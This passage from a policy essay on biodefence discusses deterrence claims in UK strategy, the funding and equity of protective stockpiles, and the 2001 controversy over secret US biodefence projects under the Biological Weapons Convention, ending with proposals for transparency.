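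The British strategy is less clear about whom it hopes to deter. Its stated mission in 2023 was to strengthen "deterrence and resilience", but the deterrence it describes relies on forensic laboratories to identify an attacker, who would then face severe repercussions. That threat of punishment works mainly on states. The 2026 progress report goes further and calls the country's scientific and health systems "a powerful deterrent to malicious threats", but offers no evidence that they have deterred anyone. The 2023 strategy also cites a government review which judged it likely that terrorists would carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030, so officials evidently didn't expect to deter everybody. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* makes the narrower and more believable claim that better forensics would help to deter hostile states.

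The case for defences holds even if they deter no one. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that would kill 10 million people, which averages out to 100,000 deaths a year. Defences that cut the death toll by 90% would save 90,000 lives a year on average without deterring anyone. If they also deterred half of all attackers, they would save another 5,000.

### Adaptation, money and unequal protection

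Attackers can study defences and plan around them. Esvelt thinks any great power, most rogue states and even a few unusually competent private groups could find ways around publicly known medicines and vaccines. This is a large part of why he prefers physical barriers. A filter catches particles whatever genes they carry, and sequencing that looks for growth doesn't depend on a list of known threats. But respirators and clean air protect only against diseases that spread through the air, so governments also need clean water, safe food and good hospital hygiene.

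Funding may be a bigger problem than adaptation, because governments lose interest between crises. The UK government's earlier progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, which covered June 2023 to June 2025, warned that the absence of a crisis "must not lead to complacency or inaction". The Tony Blair Institute agreed with the strategy's ambitions but thought the government urgently needed to deliver it faster. Britain has since published a pandemic plan backed by about £1 billion. But the government that made these commitments left office in 2026, and its successors will have to keep funding them.

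Protective equipment also expires. If a tenth of a $15 billion stockpile expires each year, replacing it costs $1.5 billion a year, and five years without funding leaves half of it out of date. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a trust fund for monitoring and testing, with money guaranteed for several years, grants that match state and local spending, and extra money released automatically in an emergency. This would help, although the legislature could later withdraw the money. Defences that people value in ordinary years, because they speed up diagnosis or reduce winter infections, are more likely to survive budget cuts.

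Poorer countries may not be able to afford any of this. For a country of 50 million people that spends $40 a head on health each year, respirators for a seventh of the population would cost about $2.1 billion at Esvelt's price, slightly more than its annual health budget. A rich country that protected only itself would still be at risk. If each case there infected 0.9 others, every infected traveller who arrived would cause nine more infections on average.

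Public funding can make access fairer. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which British public money helped to develop, went to more than 180 countries at cost, and nearly two-thirds of its roughly 3.1 billion doses went to low and lower-middle-income countries. But many of those doses arrived late, so the terms of access need to be in place before a pandemic starts. Britain and Canada are also paying to expand disease monitoring in Africa. That will help most if African health officials get the results as soon as anyone else does and have the means to act on them.

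### When defence looks like a weapons programme

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada to see whether terrorists could do so undetected, and had made only harmless bacteria there. Another Pentagon agency was planning to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

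Officials said all three projects were defensive and legal. Each had a sensible purpose. For example, nobody can be sure a vaccine works against a particular strain without testing it. But the Biological Weapons Convention allows members to keep germs for protective purposes and makes no such exception for weapons designed to spread them. Critics therefore argued that the copied bomb broke the treaty, and Clinton administration officials had argued about it among themselves.

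The timing made matters worse, since the United States had rejected the inspection protocol six weeks earlier, partly because inspectors might learn its biodefence secrets. It had also left the projects out of its annual declarations to other treaty members. A foreign government could reasonably wonder what else it was hiding. If Russia had secretly copied an American germ bomb and called the work defensive research, the United States would hardly have believed the claim.

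When one country conducts secret research, a rival may decide that it needs its own, which then appears to confirm the first country's fears. Many people in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans had secret biological weapons too.

Openness removes some of the suspicion. A government can declare where it does biodefence research, what each project is for and who pays, while keeping secret which vaccines have failed. It can have independent lawyers check a project against the treaty before it begins, and invite foreign scientists to visit. Britain is funding efforts to get more countries to submit their annual declarations and to make them more useful. Although a dishonest government could still leave projects out of its declarations, as the Soviet Union would have done, an honest one that reports its projects early won't have to explain them after a newspaper finds them.

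Governments can also spend more of their money on purely protective tools. Researchers can design a better respirator without building a biological weapon, and owning an air filter does not suggest an interest in a particular disease. Vaccines are more ambiguous, because developing them may require work with the dangerous organism, and a country that vaccinates its soldiers against a rare disease may look as if it plans to use that disease as a weapon.

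Even protective equipment such as respirators can worry a rival if only one side has enough of it. Fear that a pathogen will spread back to their own people has long discouraged states from using biological weapons, and a country that can protect its people has less to fear. Selling the equipment abroad and publishing the designs would reduce rivals' worry and make it cheaper for poorer countries to protect themselves.
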